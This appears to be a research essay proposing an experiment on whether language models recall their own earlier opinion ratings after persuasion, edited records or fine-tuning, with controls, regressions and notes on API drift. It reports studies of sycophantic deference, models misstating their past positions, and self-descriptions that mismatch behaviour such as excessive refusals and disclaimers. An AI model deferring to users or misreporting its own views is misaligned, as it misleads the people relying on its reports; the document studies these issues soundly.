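As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a language model's position, changed it and then asked the model what the original was. A few studies come close but don't test a model's memory of its own opinions. *BeliefShift* (2026) tests how well models keep track of a user's changing beliefs over several sessions. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) tests recall of the features of options, as do Zhuang and colleagues.

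In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether six open models could tell their own words from the user's. The models went through lists of word pairs in which the user supplied both words of some pairs and the model made up the second word of others. When asked about a word's source straight after each pair, the models always recognised the words they had made up. When asked after the whole list, they correctly identified the source of only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's, although the list was still in the conversation.

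Some of these errors came from a tendency to attribute words to the user. Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. The models are fairly old, and mixing up a list of word pairs is easier than misreading a single rating. Even so, the result is a reason to check whether models can recall a position that is still in their context, rather than assume they can.

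A direct test could combine parts of several existing experiments. What follows is a proposed design, which nobody has run.

### The basic protocol

1. The researchers ask a model to rate a claim from 0 to 100, and it writes down its answer (A0).
2. The conversation continues, either in a way that should change the rating or in a way that shouldn't.
3. The researchers copy the conversation. In one copy, they ask for the model's current rating (A1).
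4. In another copy, they ask, "What number did you give when I first asked about this claim?" The answer is R.

The model has to write down its first answer, because a model told to settle on a view silently may not settle on one. Researchers should ask the opening question about 20 times in fresh conversations to find the model's usual answer. If it usually answers 66 but said 70 in the test conversation, the correct recollection is 70.

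A recall test needs claims on which models differ and on which the model being tested takes a side from the start. If every model rates a claim at about 80, the model being tested can guess its original answer without remembering it. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that the share of reliable variation specific to each model in their behavioural tests ranged from about 4% for a test of academic knowledge to about 97% for tests of whether agents break rules.

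Having a user argue with the model is an easy way to make its position drift, as in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, but it may also make the model's answers sycophantic. The reading tasks that Geng and colleagues used can shift opinions without anyone in the conversation asking for a particular answer, so the test should include both methods. Geng and colleagues also found that the effect of a persuasion technique on stated beliefs depended on the model, so researchers would need a pilot study for each model.

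A recall test should include ratings that move in both directions, sometimes away from the middle of the scale. In debates that Ko and Geiping ran between different models, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward neutral whichever side they had to argue. If every rating ended near 50, researchers couldn't distinguish a model that reports its current position from one that guesses the midpoint.

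In the condition without drift, the model would have an equally long conversation about something unrelated. This would show how accurate recall is when nothing distorts it, and whether the model reports changes that never happened. The researchers should analyse every conversation in its assigned condition, including those in which the persuasion failed. Keeping only the conversations with the most drift would tend to select those with unusual first answers.

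Copying the conversation lets a model answer both questions from the same starting point, without seeing one answer when it gives the other. This avoids a problem in studies of people, where the first answer can affect the second. In the Covid study, people who gave their current view first made larger errors when they recalled the old one.

The recall question should ask for the number rather than what the model "thought", because "thought" could also refer to the stance the model took in the conversation.

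### Four kinds of record

The researchers would run the test with four versions of the record, each with and without drift, making eight conditions.

| Record | What happens to the opening answer | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The 70 stays in the conversation | Whether the model reads its own answer correctly |
| Removed | The researchers delete the 70 | What the model reports when it can't look the answer up |
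| Replaced | The researchers change the 70 to another number, such as 55 | Whether the model relies on a false record |
| Summarised | The model replaces the early turns with its own summary | Whether errors arise in writing the record or in reading it |

When a model can no longer see its earlier answer, the best response may be to say so. Researchers should count these responses separately and then ask for a best guess. They should also ask the model whether it can see each number it gives, remembers it or is estimating it, so that they don't count honest estimates as false memories.

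Researchers can remove the model's earlier answer in two useful ways. They can blank out only the number, which leaves the model's reasons in the conversation, or delete the whole opening exchange, so that the model has to infer its answer from the rest of the conversation.

Researchers who replace an answer could also check whether A1 moves toward 55, as people's attitudes moved toward false answers in the political experiments. They should vary how far the replacement is from the original answer, since small changes may be harder to notice.

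In the summary condition, the model should write some summaries before the argument and others after it. Suppose the earlier summaries correctly give the opening rating as 70, but the later ones give it as 60 on average. The model would then have misstated the rating while the original was still in its context. Researchers can find where the error arose by comparing the original rating with the one in the summary and the one the model finally reports.

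### When training causes the drift

In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers would change the model's position through fine-tuning. They would measure A0 by asking the old checkpoint the same question many times. They would get A1 from the fine-tuned model, and R by asking that model how it would have rated the claim before its latest training. For comparison, they would fine-tune another copy on unrelated text.

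Before testing recall, researchers need to confirm that the new model can describe its *current* position. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to make decisions for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. After 1,000 training steps, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 on the decisions but about 0.25 on a measure of whether it reported the preferences faithfully. By step 3,000, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included self-reports. If the model had failed to describe an older preference at step 1,000, that would have been weak evidence of poor recall, because it could barely describe the new one.

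The researchers could also train one copy of a model to rate a claim at 70 and another to rate it at 10, then train both until they rate it at 40. They would then ask each copy how it rated the claim before the last round of training. If both give the same answer, their weights probably hold no usable information about the earlier rating. If the copy first trained to answer 70 reports a higher number than the other, some information has survived.

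That information might be indirect. For example, the copy that started at 70 on the meat question might still disapprove of leather and infer from this that it used to disapprove of meat. So the researchers should also compare the two copies' current answers to related questions.

### What each control rules out

The most important control is an outside observer, a second model that reads the same text as the first, is given the first model's current rating, and makes a guess, G, at its original rating. If the record contains a false number, the observer sees it too. The observer's own opinions could affect its guess, so researchers should use several models and average their guesses. One observer should be a fresh copy of the model under test, told that it is reading about another assistant. If the copy gives the same answers as the model under test, that model's report can be explained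 without memory.

The researchers would also ask the model what number a typical AI assistant would have given at the start. If the model gives the same number for its own earlier position, it may be describing assistants in general rather than remembering its own answer.

Another version of the test would attribute the opening answer to a different assistant and ask the model to recall it. If the model makes the same errors, it probably has trouble finding numbers in long conversations. Errors that occur only when it recalls its own answers would suggest something like a bias toward appearing consistent.

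To detect deference, the researchers would compare the model's answers to the neutral question with its answers to leading ones. Some leading questions would suggest a number close to the model's current position, and others a number on the far side of its original position, such as 90. A deferential model should move toward the suggested number in both cases. The researchers would need to word each suggestion in several ways. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) ranked models by how readily they gave way and found that the ranking mostly held on new questions. But rewording the mildest challenge, a bare expression of doubt, produced a rather different ranking (a rank correlation of 0.59).

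The last control tests Ross's prediction that people reconstruct the past from their beliefs about change. Before asking for R, the researchers would tell some copies that models' ratings usually change a lot in conversations like this one, and others that they usually stay the same. Suppose the record is gone, the user has argued the rating down, and the model now answers 40. If Ross is right, copies told that ratings change should give a higher R, perhaps 60, and copies told that ratings stay the same should give one closer to 40.

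Neither instruction mentions a direction, so the model would have to infer from the argument that its rating used to be higher. The observers should receive the same instructions, since an outsider relying on inference would respond to them in the same way. Neither instruction should make a difference when the 70 is still visible, and if one does, the model is deferring to the instruction.

### Separating memory from inference

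Across many conversations, the researchers could estimate how much each source contributes to the recalled position with a regression:

R = b₀ + b₁A0 + b₂A1 + b₃G + error

The coefficients mean the following:

- **b₁** is how much higher the recalled position is when the original was one point higher, among conversations with the same current position and the same outside guess. A positive value means that the model has information about its original answer that the observer lacks.
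- **b₂** is the pull of the current position beyond the weight that an observer would give it.
- **b₃** is how closely the recollection follows an outsider's inference.
- **b₀** is a constant, which takes up any general tendency to recall high or low numbers.

A model that always recalls its original answer correctly, whatever the observer guesses, would have b₁ = 1 and all other coefficients equal to zero. A model that always repeats its current position would have b₂ = 1 instead. When the record is intact, the observer can also read the original answer, so G equals A0 and the regression can't separate their effects. The simple error R − A0 is enough in that condition.

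Even a positive b₁ doesn't prove memory. A model that has lost its opening answer might ignore the argument, answer the question afresh and come close to 70, because that is roughly what it usually says. To check for this, the researchers can split A0 into the model's usual answer and the amount by which it differed this time:

A0 = usual answer + deviation, for example 70 = 66 + 4

A model that answers the question afresh will tend to say 66 whether its original answer was 62 or 70. Only a model with some trace of the original conversation should recall higher numbers when its original answer was above 66 and lower numbers when it was below.

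The meat example shows why the observer matters. Suppose the researchers delete the opening 70 and ask for it after the argument. The model's current rating is 40, it recalls 46, and the observer guesses 48:

- the model's recall bias = (70 − 46) / (70 − 40) = 24 / 30 = 0.8
- the observer's bias = (70 − 48) / (70 − 40) = 22 / 30 ≈ 0.73
- the difference = (48 − 46) / (70 − 40) = 2 / 30 ≈ 0.07

A recall bias of 0.8 overstates the model's failure of self-knowledge here. The observer, who had no earlier position to remember, made 22 points of the same 24-point error, so only 2 points exceed what an outsider would infer. If the observer had guessed 68, the excess would have been 22 points.

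We can't tell from one conversation how the model arrived at 46. It might have given the original position a weight of 0.2 and the current one a weight of 0.8, since 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46. Or it might have reasoned like the observer and ended up 2 points below the observer's guess. Suppose a second conversation has the same two ratings, but the surviving text contains the model's forceful opening arguments and the observer guesses 65. A model that takes the weighted average would still say 46, but one that reasons like the observer would say about 63. The regression makes this comparison across all the conversations.

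These are the patterns that would support each explanation:

| Explanation | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | With an intact record, R matches A0 despite drift and leading questions. With a replaced record, R matches the false number. After fine-tuning, b₁ is positive, and copies with different pasts give different answers. |
| Reconstruction | Without a record, b₃ is large and b₁ is close to zero. Telling the model that ratings usually change, or usually don't, shifts R, and shifts the observer's guess in the same way. |
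| Deference | R is accurate when the question is neutral but follows the user's suggestion when there is one, even with the 70 visible. |
| Guessing | Repeated answers vary widely or cluster around one number, such as 50, whatever the original was. All the coefficients except b₀ are close to zero. |

A single model could show several of these patterns. It might read an intact record perfectly, reconstruct a missing record, and defer to a confident user in both cases. A large b₂ without a record would be harder to interpret, because the model could be assuming that its view hasn't changed, or it could be answering about its present view instead of its past one.

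### How repeatable the answers are

The test depends on being able to tell drift from ordinary variation. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, provides useful benchmarks from ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas. For three of the models, Huang sent identical prompts again after a gap and checked how often the answers matched:

| Model | Gap | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
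| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Four weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% |

Even for Luna, the changes mostly cancelled out. Its average stance across all the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a single answer may be unreliable even when the average is steady.

Wording matters more than repetition. Huang had models rate each course of action and its alternative in 24 ways, varying the length of the scale, which end meant "acceptable" and how the question was phrased. The stance was the difference between the two averages:

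stance = average acceptability of the action − average acceptability of the alternative

In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between versions of a question came from wording, and only about 10% came from repeating the same version. Depending on the model and its settings, the typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, equivalent to roughly 5 to 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 2-point excess in the meat example is smaller than this spread. Researchers should therefore measure A0 and A1 with the same set of wordings, average the results, and give little weight to differences of a few points.

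Yes-or-no questions are especially risky. Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and somewhat favored whichever answer came last. A model like this may say no both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. If A0 came from the first question and A1 from the second, the model would appear to have reversed its position. Free text is a good alternative. When models stated their decisions in their own words, two other models classified the statements and agreed on 99.3% of them, and the results correlated well with the ratings (median 0.87).

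Repeating the same few questions can't make up for testing too few claims. Huang's experiment had 1.35 million trials, but its statistical uncertainty depended on the number of dilemmas, which was at most 18 in the main comparisons. For a recall test, 60 claims with 20 conversations each would be better than 6 claims with 200 each.

### Changes behind the same model name

A provider can also change a model, or the way it runs, without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 *endpoints*, the addresses through which companies offer models to developers. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them over more than four months. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. One provider told the researchers that it regularly makes changes but wouldn't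 give details.

Some changes are large enough to ruin an experiment. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, one result for Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by 29 percentage points when the researchers sent identical prompts again. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same task for 18 months and found that a single change to an endpoint in November 2024 shifted performance considerably within a day.

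A model that answers consistently on one day may still answer differently on another. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label all five times on each of two days, but for one or two of the 70 prompts, the label changed between days. Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers ran on their own hardware with settings designed for repeatability, produced identical text for each prompt every time, across 700 outputs.

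The time of day and the day of the week may also affect results. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles explained about 20% of the variation in the model's average score and together moved it by up to 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may process requests less thoroughly when demand is high. The study used only one problem and one model, so the size of the effect could be different for opinions.

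These problems matter less when A0, A1 and R all come from one conversation lasting a few minutes than they do for the fine-tuning test or any comparison between months. Researchers could guard against them by running an open model on their own machines. With a rented model, they could mix the conditions throughout the day, so that a change affects all of them equally, and keep sending a fixed set of unrelated prompts. If the answers to those prompts shift as well, the cause is probably not the experiment.

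### Whether the ratings mean anything

A model's ratings of itself can be very consistent and still be a poor guide to its behavior. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits specific to AI models, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times, and its answers were very consistent. Contreras then collected the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

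The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched these ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. Unreliable ratings weren't the main reason for the mismatch, because the raters' judgments correlated at 0.51 with those of a panel of AI judges. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation between self-description and behaviour was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation (0.40), and with 25 models even that figure is imprecise.

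*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also found consistent answers from nine models on seven questionnaires designed for people. But the answers shifted between Chinese and English, and 13.3% of the questions got no valid answer even after retries. The rate was 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. A recall test should therefore use one language and count a refusal as a result. Researchers who drop conversations that began with a refusal can't find out whether the model later claimed to have answered.

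Contreras compared different models on their habits, so the gap might be smaller for one model's moral opinions before and after a change. The recall question still makes sense despite the gap, because a model that wrote 70 either reports 70 later or doesn't, whether or not the 70 predicts what it would do. But accurate recall of a rating wouldn't show that the model knows how its behaviour has changed. To test that, the researchers would need to record its choices in realistic tasks before and after the drift, and then ask what it chose the first time.

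### What a developer could do now

Developers can check whether a model's positions have changed without waiting for this experiment. Before each update, they could ask the model a fixed set of questions in several wordings and give it some tasks that reveal its behaviour. They should save the full answers with the exact prompts, settings, model version and date. After the update, they can run the same set again and compare the results.

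Records cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. If a new concern comes up in June, the developer can question the March checkpoint directly, as long as it still runs. The developer should ask each question several times, because the newer model can't reasonably be expected to match the old model's answers more closely than those answers match each other.

For long conversations, the software can store each rating as a number, along with the question and the date, separately from any summary the model writes. When a user asks about the model's earlier view, the software can show the model this record.

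A business that rents a model needs to take its own measurements before the provider changes it. The business can also watch for unannounced changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts whose answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the model, then sends them repeatedly to check whether the pattern of answers shifts. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and the researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints. An alert shows only that the model has changed somehow, so the business would still have to rerun its value questions to find out whether the model's positions had changed.
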